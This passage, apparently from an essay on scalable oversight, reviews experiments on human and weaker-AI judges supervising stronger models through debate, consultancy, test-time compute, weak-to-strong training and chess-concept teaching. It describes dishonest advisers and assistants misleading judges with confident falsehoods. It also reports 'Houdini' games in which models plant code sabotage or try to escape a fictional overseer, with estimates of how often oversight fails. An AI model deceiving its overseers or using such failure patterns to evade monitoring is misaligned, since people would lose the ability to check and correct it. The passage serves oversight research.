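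So most of the contrast comes from what voting added. Without the assistant, voting raised the exam score by 9 points and the story score by only 1. With the assistant, it raised the exam score by 3 points and the story score by 9. A likely explanation is that unaided exam candidates know different things and can usefully pool their knowledge, while four people who haven't read a story have little to pool. With the assistant, readers who had found different passages could outvote each other's mistakes. The exam candidates had all been talking to the same assistant and may have picked up the same false claims, which voting can't correct. Bowman and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

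### Checking a quotation and checking a fact

The two groups also used the assistant differently. On the stories, the most reliable strategy was to ask for a quotation containing the answer, then search the text to check that it was real. Even a paraphrase often included a term worth searching for, such as "radium gun". The readers did worse on questions of interpretation, such as what message a story conveyed, because the assistant tended to invent things or read too much into weak evidence.

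The exam group had no text to search, so they checked the assistant's answers against each other. They asked for definitions and specific facts before asking about the question as a whole. They also asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation in between so that the assistant wouldn't just repeat its earlier answer. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Their conversations averaged 10.9 turns and two restarts per question. The readers, who had limited time, averaged 6.3 turns and almost no restarts.

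Cross-examination like this can expose an assistant that contradicts itself, but not one that is consistently wrong. One participant had to say which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. In separate conversations, the assistant denied that it was the laissez-faire style and that it was the authoritarian one. Its answers conflicted on whether authoritarian leadership had come second or last, but both credited a democratic or participative style, and the participant wrongly chose "democratic". Bowman and colleagues present this conversation as an example of misleading arguments from the model. They say that participants sometimes accepted confident, plausible falsehoods because they knew little about the subject and had few ways to check.

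The participants' confidence is consistent with this pattern. On average, readers were 38% confident and 49% accurate without the assistant, and 75% confident and 77% accurate with it, so their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. The exam group was well calibrated without the assistant (54% confident, 57% accurate) but somewhat overconfident with it (80% confident, 75% accurate). Their typical gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 6 points to 12.

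*Confirmation bias* reanalysed the data and found that participants in the exam group were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one turn with the assistant. The longer conversations may not have caused the errors, since people probably talk longer about hard questions. But the finding suggests that much of the improvement came from participants answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise going along with the assistant, rather than from questioning it.

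A rough calculation shows what score that rule could produce. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-option questions, and guesses whenever they don't know, knows about 43% of the answers. If they accept the assistant's answer on the other 57%, and the assistant is right 57.2% of the time on those too, they would score 75.6%, compared with the exam group's actual score of 75.4%. The same calculation for the stories gives 72.0%, and the readers scored 76.8%.

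The calculation is crude, because the assistant probably does worse than usual on questions that people find hard. If so, the rule would score lower, and the exam group's questioning must have helped. Still, the numbers are what one would expect if hurried readers caught some of the assistant's mistakes and exam candidates mostly deferred to it. Deferring is not oversight, and it raises the score only while people know things that the model doesn't. *Confirmation bias* points out that this advantage shrinks as models improve.

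### The speed-reader and the trivia expert

The person left out of the exam group scored 84% without help and, like the 89% scorer left out of the story group, did better than the assistant. Bowman and colleagues couldn't completely rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they thought one was unusually good at speed-reading and the other at trivia.

A sandwiching experiment can't use such people, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them also removes those the assistant was least likely to help. Because one person in five was excluded from each group, the results show how much an assistant helps people who need it.

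The two exceptions, the speed-reader and the trivia expert, were also exceptions for different reasons. The speed-reader's accuracy rose unusually fast, so five minutes was enough. The trivia expert's accuracy had an unusually high ceiling, which no time limit would have revealed.

The experiment can't show that oversight works better when judges lack time than when they lack knowledge. Nobody did both tasks, and the tasks differ in much more than what the judges lacked. For example, the assistant had the whole story in front of it in one task but had to answer exam questions from memory in the other. The groups were also tiny. Even if we ignore the differences between people, the 8-point gap between the two assisted votes has a standard error of about 5 points, because each vote covered only 100 questions.

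If the exam group really knew 43% of the answers, they were partly informed judges with an assistant that could answer some questions they couldn't. An overseer who has never learned the relevant concepts would be in a worse position.

### Half an hour with a search engine

The exam group had plenty of time but no reference books, so their results don't show what an ignorant judge could achieve with both time and references. GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) tested this with a set of science questions. Skilled people from outside each subject answered the questions with unrestricted access to the web. These non-experts spent more than half an hour on a question, on average, and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Experts in the subject got 65%.

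This result is much better evidence of a capability gap than an experiment with a five-minute limit could provide. The non-experts were clever, could look things up, and took several times as long as the readers in the QuALITY experiment, yet they did only slightly better than chance. They might have done better with a week on each question. The questions are "Google-proof" by design, so the result shows that such gaps exist, but not that they are common. Even the experts missed about a third of the questions, so unfamiliarity was only part of the difficulty.

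Judges who know less than the model can also become more confident in a wrong answer after researching it. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias*, people read long answers by GPT-4 and then researched them online. One group also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups were more confident in the answers afterward, even when the answers were wrong.

A reader can check whether a quotation appears in a story by searching for it. The results of a web search on a technical question are harder to judge, because the search usually finds something, and a person who doesn't know the subject may not be able to tell whether it supports the answer or merely uses the same words. The participants also knew that the model was right most of the time, which gave them a reason to read ambiguous sources in its favour.

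The other experiment in the same paper tested a way to counteract this bias. It used questions that are hard for people without specialist knowledge, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the 192 participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it, and the other half went straight to the conversation. Reading both sides made people more accurate on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong but not more accurate overall, presumably because it also put some people off correct answers. Any method that makes judges more sceptical faces this problem, because a judge who can't tell good answers from bad ones will doubt both.

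### When arguments help

Debate is supposed to make up for a judge's lack of knowledge, because each debater has a reason to point out what the other has left out or got wrong. But most of the human experiments used stories that any judge could have understood.

In the 90-second experiment by Parrish and colleagues, some judges saw only the story. Others also saw short excerpts that writers had chosen to support each answer, and a third group saw the story, the excerpts and the writers' arguments. On the roughly half of questions that met both of the researchers' tests for a tempting wrong answer, accuracy was 68% with the story alone, 73% with excerpts, and 72% with excerpts and arguments. The excerpts seem to have improved accuracy, and adding the arguments didn't improve it further.

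One possible reason is that judges had to read the help within the same 90 seconds, although most of them didn't run out of time. In the main experiment, the typical judge with arguments submitted an answer after 57 seconds. The help could include two arguments of up to 500 characters each and about five excerpts of up to 250 characters each, or as many as 370 words in total. Most people would need about a minute and a half to read that much, which leaves no time for the story. In the pilot, when the limit was 60 seconds, some judges complained that they couldn't get through the arguments.

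A second experiment makes a shortage of reading time an even less likely explanation. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) first measured how long judges spent on the arguments and the story when they weren't rushed. They then allowed five minutes per judgement, which should have been enough for most people to consider both. They also added a reply to each argument. Judges who saw only excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also saw the arguments and replies were right 72.2% of the time. When the researchers discouraged judges from answering unless they were fairly sure, accuracy fell in both conditions because people abstained more often, but the arguments still made no reliable difference.

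These judges were short of time, and the excerpts helped by showing them where to look. They could then presumably work out most of the arguments' points for themselves. Parrish and colleagues thought debate might still be useful for highly technical tasks, where judges would understand much less of an excerpt.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same kind of story but didn't let the judge see it. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. The debaters were people too, and most participants were on New York University's debate team. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge talked to one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

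Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. The best achievable score was probably about 92.5%, because some of the questions were flawed or ambiguous. Debate's advantage didn't come from quoting more of the story, since debaters revealed 3.5% of it on average and consultants revealed 5.8%. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which an opposing debater could have supplied.

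The results differ from those of the two earlier studies partly because the teams made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments with judges who saw only excerpts. Michael and colleagues had no condition in which judges saw only the quotations, so it isn't clear how well judges would have done with those alone. Their debates also had more rounds, and judges could press a debater on a weak point. The debaters' skill seems to have mattered as well. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference.

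Michael and colleagues hoped to learn about judges who know less than the systems they supervise, but their judges lacked information that the debaters could supply. In a long enough debate, the debaters could reveal the whole story and close the gap. The researchers acknowledge this and call it a limited kind of gap in expertise. Every quotation was in ordinary English, so the judge, unlike the layperson with the topology proof, could see why it mattered.

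Judges didn't always recognise good evidence even in stories. In 38% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, judges had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater had played on a false intuition. Some of these mistakes would presumably be more common on technical subjects, where people's intuitions are worse.

### Lay judges and unfamiliar science

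More recent studies use real scientific questions instead of hidden stories, so the gap comes from the judge's own ignorance or mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as how homemade cloth masks compare with surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They spent about 11 minutes on each claim. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates between two copies of GPT-4o, which had scientific sources to cite. With a single adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

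The consultancy results also show that advisers were more persuasive when they were right. Judges who started out wrong switched to the correct answer 75% of the time when their adviser argued for it, but judges who started out right still gave up the correct answer 51% of the time when their adviser argued against it.

Most people had opinions about COVID-19 by then, so the study tested prejudice as much as lack of knowledge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, used ten less familiar topics, including mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and very fast supercomputers. It analysed 507 decisions by lay judges across five conditions. The judges chose between two statements, read three rounds of debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers told the judges not to look anything up, and balanced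 the groups so that roughly half of the judges began with a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever achieved controlled fusion.

In the main result, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Nineteen of them corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. Among 80 people who questioned a single adviser, 16 corrected a wrong answer and 18 abandoned a right one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than after a debate. Something similar happened to people who researched GPT-4's answers online.

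The improvement after debate is encouraging, but the final score is low. Guessing between two options gives 50%, and 57.6% from 92 people isn't clearly better. The group also started unusually far below chance, which left more room to improve. Two other groups also read the debates before discussing them, one with other people and one with AI models. After reading, but before discussion, their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48% to 59%. This is probably a fairer estimate of the debates' effect, but about four in ten judges still had the wrong answer.

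Combining judges' decisions helped somewhat. When the researchers grouped the decisions of people who had read the same debate into threes and took a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, as people who discussed a debate were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. The study also tried AI models as judges, with mixed results.

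These judges lacked knowledge, but mostly knowledge that is easy to supply. One question was whether a European fusion experiment had produced a record 59 megajoules of energy or had failed to sustain any fusion. A layperson can understand both statements without knowing which is true, and could find out with a quick web search if the rules allowed it. Because the judges weren't allowed to look things up, a missing fact became a capability gap, as with the forbidden dictionary.

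The researchers say that their questions were difficult because the content was unfamiliar, that answering them didn't require long chains of reasoning, and that no specialist had verified the statements. GPQA's non-experts had a deeper problem, since searching the web for half an hour barely helped them. None of these experiments had humans judge a debate about that kind of question. It is therefore unclear whether an honest debater could get a layperson to see why an answer in graduate chemistry is wrong, or whether the layperson would just be choosing which of two experts to believe.

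## What happens when a weaker AI model takes the overseer's place?

Researchers can come closer to isolating the effect of an overseer's ability with AI judges than with people, since they can't remove a chemist's knowledge of chemistry and leave the rest of the person unchanged. A developer decides how large a model is and how long it trains, which largely determines its ability. Whoever runs the model decides how many tokens it may write before it answers, which is roughly its time on the question. Because these controls are separate, researchers can test whether a small model that thinks for longer does as well as a large one.

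### Ten times the training, a fifteenth of the search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra thinking makes up for less training in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 programs with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. During a game, the network suggests promising moves and a search explores where they lead, so a larger search amounts to thinking for longer.

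On a nine-by-nine board, a program with ten times as much training as another needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. A program that searched 300 positions per move would therefore be about evenly matched with one that had trained ten times as much and searched 20. More search could make up for less training only up to a point, because each program's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew and eventually flattened out. Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily. His explanation is that training has to improve play in every position, while a search only has to improve the next move.

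Hex also suits this trade unusually well. Its rules determine exactly who has won, so even a program with an untrained network could find the best move through a large enough search, using no information beyond the rules.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar trade in language models in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They gave school competition mathematics problems to a version of Google's PaLM 2 and let it think for longer, either by revising its answers or by searching through many attempts using a *verifier*, a model that scores solutions. They compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered straight away.

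To make the comparison fair, they gave both sides the same total computation, including training. The amount of extra thinking that the smaller model could afford therefore depended on how heavily people would use it. With little use, the saving on training pays for a great deal of thinking per question. Their formula gives these multiples for a model 14 times smaller:

| Tokens written in use, per training token | Extra thinking the smaller model can afford |
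|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

On easy and medium questions, extra thinking was often a better use of compute than a larger model. On the hardest questions, it helped very little, and the larger model usually did better. Snell and colleagues concluded that compute for training and compute for thinking are not interchangeable one for one.

Snell and colleagues sorted the questions by how often the smaller model got them right in 2,048 attempts, which predicted the value of extra thinking better than human-written difficulty labels did. The "hardest" questions were therefore the ones this model could hardly ever answer, and a different model might have needed only a little more time on them. They chose mathematics because they expected extra thinking to help most when a model already had the basic knowledge, so their results are little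 evidence about a model that lacks it.

### Where extra thinking stops helping

Extra computation can sometimes make up for a model's smaller size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters, given extra computation, beat a model with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems. On coding tasks, *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found that eight attempts from a smaller model could match or exceed a single attempt from a 32-billion-parameter model, at lower cost.

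But a separate model scored the steps of the one-billion-parameter model's solutions, and the best way to use the computation depended heavily on which scorer it had. An overseer in real use also needs someone or something to score its steps, and often the overseer itself is supposed to be the scorer.

In other results, the exchange fails abruptly. *OMEGA* (2025) gave leading models of the time up to 32 attempts at mathematical puzzles of increasing complexity. In one family of puzzles about letters, the success rate approached 100% at low complexity and fell to zero at the sixth level. A standard algorithm needs to track only 36 states to solve one of the sixth-level puzzles, so the models didn't fail because they ran out of room to think. That algorithm was probably in their training data, so a lack of knowledge may not have been the cause either.

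Zero successes in 32 attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries would fail all 32 about 97% of the time. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the same point about much larger budgets, where a success that nobody has observed may still be possible but rare. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a plateau can also come from the experiment, if a timeout or a cap on turns stops the model from using the extra computation.

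How close a model appears to its ceiling also depends on whether one measures the gain per token or per doubling of tokens. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter models with various limits on their thinking. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 37.8% with 2,000 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. The gain per token fell quickly, but the second doubling still added about 7 points, compared with about 9 for the first. On this evidence, the model still needed more time at 8,000 tokens.

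Extra thinking has a clearer limit when a model lacks the facts it needs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) distinguishes a model that has the information but hasn't fully used it from one that doesn't have enough information. On questions that depend on obscure facts, extra thinking raised one model's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it could search for documents, and roughly halved its rate of made-up answers. Without search, the model had only what it remembered from training, and thinking was a poor substitute for looking things up. The search tool turned the missing facts into a time gap because the model could use extra time to find them, as the translator could look up an unfamiliar noun in a dictionary.

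The model that thinks longer isn't reliably the better one, either. On a legal reasoning task in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), a Qwen3 model used about 9,600 tokens per question and got 79% right, while GPT-5 used about 3,200 and got 92%. Models generally wrote more on the questions they got wrong, perhaps only because those were harder.

### A bigger judge or a slower one

A few experiments on checking answers, which is closer to an overseer's job, vary both the judge's size and its thinking time. *Hard2Verify* (2025) asked models to check solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step for mistakes. Two of the judges, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, are OpenAI models from the same family. The scores below fall both when a judge misses errors and when it rejects correct steps.

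| Judge | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 |

Giving the judge more time to think raised its score by 11 to 13 points, while using a model six times the size raised it by only 2 to 4. The large judge with little time to think scored far below the small judge with more time.

The judges also did better with one long evaluation of a step than with several quick ones. Collecting many rushed verdicts on the same step did not substantially improve the results, which suggests that the errors were not simply random ones that a vote would cancel out.

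*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had models grade written proofs. With more reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120B agreed more often with the reference grades on whether a proof passed, rising from 72% at the minimal setting to 84% at the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 84% of the time both at its default setting and after its thinking had roughly quadrupled to about 10,400 tokens per proof. Ten of its 200 verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out.

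The two judges graded different samples, so the matching 84% may be a coincidence. But the accuracy curve predicts this contrast between a judge that is short of time and one that is already near its ceiling. Gemini's ceiling may be partly due to the reference grades, since graders can disagree about a proof. More thinking within the tested range would not have revealed what Gemini was missing.

Reasoning before giving a verdict seems to help AI judges that are capable enough to use it but not capable enough to judge well without it. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of text and images, found that reasoning clearly helped judges with eight billion parameters but did little for those with about 30 billion. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a judge with only 0.6 billion parameters stayed below 50% on difficult comparisons even when it reasoned first.

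The effect of a token limit also depends on the subject being judged. *SLMJury* (2026) ran judges with limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens, and the same judge did better with the long limit in some domains and with the short one in others. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), where judges assessed how well AI agents were using a computer, some models did worse with a little reasoning than with none, perhaps because the small allowance cut their reasoning short. Higher reasoning effort also made two of the judges overestimate what the agents could feasibly do. Limiting an AI judge's reasoning can therefore weaken it, have no effect or even improve it, so an experimenter has to check which has happened.

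### Hidden articles and open questions

In debate experiments, stronger models help the weak judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used Gemini Pro 1.5 for the debaters and four models, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, as judges. It covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. On some tasks only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer, and on others the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The table compares debate with letting the judge answer alone, without the article.

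| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Every judge, including the weakest, did better when given the hidden article than with debate, as one would expect when the judge's disadvantage is missing information.

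The right-hand column is closer to a capability gap, and it provides little evidence that debate helps. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to use the arguments and that Pro 1.5 gained nothing from them because it was as strong as the debaters. If so, only GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 are informative, and debate had a small benefit for one and no clear benefit for the other.

Asking the judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict made no significant difference or made them worse, possibly because a weak judge's own reasoning distracted it from better reasoning in the debate. Unlike the judges in *Hard2Verify*, models like these had not yet been trained to reason at length, so they may have been unable to use extra time, and the result doesn't rule out a time gap.

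In another comparison, the stronger model chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly 84% of the time on the tasks with nothing hidden. A judge with a single adviser mostly accepted the choice, right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices but also rejected some right ones. The people who read GPT-4's arguments for both answers also rejected some right answers because they were sceptical.

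### Checking a solution the judge couldn't find

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, withholds no information from the judge. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, can agree or disagree with the solution. The judge, a weaker model, then decides whether the solution is right. The comparison condition has no critic.

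The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares that change according to an unstated rule and must apply that rule to a new grid. The table gives the share of problems that each model solved alone and the change in the judge's score when a critic took part. The score gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

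| Task | Debaters (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

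The two small changes were not statistically significant. The improvement in the top row fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt.

The size of the gap in solve rates doesn't explain whether debate helped. It helped across gaps of 50 and 8.5 points, but not across one of 13. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

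The researchers read transcripts of correct verdicts to measure how often the judges did their own checking. The three judges that benefited did so in at least 91% of the full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases without a critic but only 31% with one, seemingly because it left the work to the critic. The critic was no better than the judge in these cases, so the judge lost little by not checking. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in two, so the results can't show how much each one matters.

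Elasky and colleagues write that five pairings support a hypothesis, not a law, and that the two conditions may partly reflect how capable the models were in general.

Gemini 3 Flash is the most interesting judge in the table because it solved only one puzzle in eight. It could still use a critic's objection, since anyone who can read the grids can test a proposed rule against the examples, which is much easier than discovering the rule. Flash is like the reader who hasn't found the captain's letter but understands it when somebody points to it. The solve rates come from a single setting, so they don't show how much of the 50-point gap Flash could have closed by thinking for longer.

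Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. The useful objections were apparently ones the judge could verify immediately. If the judge hadn't understood why an objection mattered, more rounds might have been necessary, or might not have helped.

### One number for the gap

It would be convenient to describe all these gaps on a single scale. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, do this with Elo ratings. They treat oversight as a contest between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, a usually stronger model that tries to get past it. If their ratings in that contest are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

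p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent should win about 9% of the time. Skill at a particular contest differs from general ability, so each model also gets a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues propose that skill at a contest stays flat until general ability reaches some minimum, then rises in a straight line, and goes flat again once there is nothing left to learn. Below the minimum, extra general ability doesn't help, just as a toddler who is brighter than other toddlers still won't win at chess.

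They fitted these lines to four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. The estimates allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
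| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%.

The same general gap produced different results in different games, and the size of the gap doesn't explain why. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their sabotaged programs worked. Their working sabotage was no harder to detect than that of weaker Houdinis. Someone who saw only the ratings might have thought the overseers were failing to understand cleverer attacks.

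A rating also applies only to a particular thinking budget. Jones's Hex programs became stronger or weaker when he changed the size of their search, even though the networks stayed the same. Two judges can therefore have equal ratings, or equal scores at a single time limit, when one lacks time and the other lacks ability. The choice of opponent can matter too, because Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. Jones notes that this assumption fails completely in a game like rock-paper-scissors. It could also fail for overseers if each type of judge has its own blind spot and each type of attack exploits a different one.

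### Training on a weaker model's labels

Debate tries to improve the weak judge's verdicts. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead accepted the weak verdicts and studied what a strong model learned from them. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with mistakes. They then trained a large model on the small model's labels, and trained another copy on correct labels to see how well it could have done. Their measure is the share of the gap recovered:

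(large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct labels − small model).

If the small model scored 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the share would be 15/30, or half. Burns and colleagues found about this share on standard language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. An adjustment that encouraged GPT-4 to stay confident when it disagreed with its labels raised the share to nearly 80%. The results were much worse when the models had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

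Burns and colleagues list several ways in which their experiment differs from people supervising a superhuman model. One is that GPT-4 had never been trained to predict what small models say, so it could not easily copy their mistakes. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people say. If it learned to copy its human supervisors, including their mistakes, it would become the human simulator from the story of the guarded diamond. In that case, the experiment would have understated how common this failure is.

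GPT-4's training text also contained examples of people doing similar tasks well. A skill demonstrated in a model's training text may be easier to bring out than one that no person has written down. Burns and colleagues made a first attempt to address this by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a stronger network that had learned from images without labels. The stronger network still did considerably better than AlexNet. But people can recognise the objects in these images, so the result doesn't show that the method works for knowledge beyond human reach.

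The small model may also make different kinds of mistakes from a person. Burns and colleagues point out that its errors depend on the example and are harder to correct than random ones. When a hurried reviewer misses a bug in one file but not in the next, the errors are closer to random noise, which a model can learn to ignore if it has enough examples. But a model can learn a consistent mistake as a rule, such as when an outmatched reviewer rejects every proof that uses an unfamiliar method. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether their results hold with human supervisors, for example by having eight-year-olds label data for today's strongest models. There is already evidence of at least one relevant difference, since lay people in the 2026 study of unfamiliar science corrected themselves after debates and the weaker AI judges didn't.

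### Missing concepts or missing reliability?

A small model may make errors because it lacks a concept, or because it has the concept but often fails to apply it. The difference shows up when the model answers the same question many times. If a judge is right on 70% of its attempts at a two-option question, the majority answer from 11 attempts will be right about 92% of the time. If the judge has a misconception and is right on only 30% of attempts, the majority answer will be right about 8% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the general problem: more attempts keep producing correct answers, but choosing the most common answer soon stops helping and can make results worse.

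Researchers can test whether a weaker model lacks an ability or only uses it unreliably by comparing how often it succeeds on one attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in many. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* uses this comparison for models that have had parts removed to make them smaller. In an invented example, a full model solves 60% of problems on the first attempt and 95% within a thousand attempts, while a cut-down version solves 30% on the first attempt. If the smaller model reaches 90% within a thousand attempts, it has mostly lost reliability. If it reaches only 45%, it has probably lost the ability to solve many of the problems.

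This works for open-ended problems, such as writing a program that passes a test, but not directly for yes-or-no verdicts, because a judge that guesses at random has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five tries. The judge would have to give an answer that is harder to guess, such as which line is faulty.

Some small judges have more knowledge than their quick verdicts suggest. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons between answers. When the model answered without thinking, 43% of its verdicts changed if the two answers were swapped. With thinking, a model of the same size scored 84%, about as well as the far more powerful GPT-5.6 without reasoning. This improvement suggests that the small model already had most of the knowledge it needed, although the unstable verdicts alone could have come from guessing.

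Other errors persist. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) found that combining different weak judges improved accuracy by up to 8.5% over the best single one and helped more than collecting extra scores from each. Extra scores from the same judge should have helped nearly as much if the judges had just been erratic, so each judge probably had consistent weaknesses that others could cover. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that when several judges share a weakness, adding more of them can make a wrong answer more likely to get through. It also found that stronger models' wrong answers passed fixed checks more often.

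A stronger judge may lose its advantage over a weaker one when the model being judged is strong enough. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had weaker and stronger models check answers. Both kinds of judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers that the strongest model gave to questions requiring reasoning in ordinary language, and the weaker judge rejected slightly more of them than the stronger one did. Replacing the weaker judge with the stronger one would have made little difference overall.

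A small language model is also an odd substitute for an outmatched person. It has usually been trained on text about compact sets, organic chemistry and the laws of several countries, but it applies that knowledge erratically. The layperson with the topology proof has never learned the concepts but can follow a simple argument consistently. A method that makes a small model more reliable, by giving it more time or a critic to prompt it, might work completely on the model and still help that person very little.

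## Can people learn what only the model understands, or check it without learning it?

The layperson with the topology proof could either learn the missing concept or find a way to check the proof without it. A capability gap matters much less if either is quick enough to be practical. Researchers have tried both with machines that outperform people, mostly in board games and mathematics, where it is easier to establish who is right.

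### Twelve puzzles from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games and became far stronger than any person, so it may have ideas about the game that no person has had. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for such ideas inside the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Some of AlphaZero's advantage comes from computing power, which resembles a time gap because a person who could examine as many positions might find the same moves. Schut and colleagues looked instead for knowledge that people lack, or new ways of using knowledge they have.

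When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many continuations and settles on one. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at each step of the chosen continuation and of some inferior ones. They then looked for a set of weights, v, such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t,

where z⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and z⁻ is the activity along an inferior one. Whatever v measures is then at least as strong in the line that AlphaZero prefers. (For plans that prevent something, the inequality runs the other way.) Among the sets of weights that qualified, they took the one with the smallest total, which tends to use few of the numbers and so to isolate a single idea. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This favours ideas that the program learned late in its training.

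The method produced many candidates, including ideas that people already know and ideas that apply to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. It had chosen the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on others. Training on a useful concept's examples should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

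To find the new concepts, the researchers compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from human games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced about 5% more independent patterns of activity. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's patterns than from the human patterns, which removed another 27.1%. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests.

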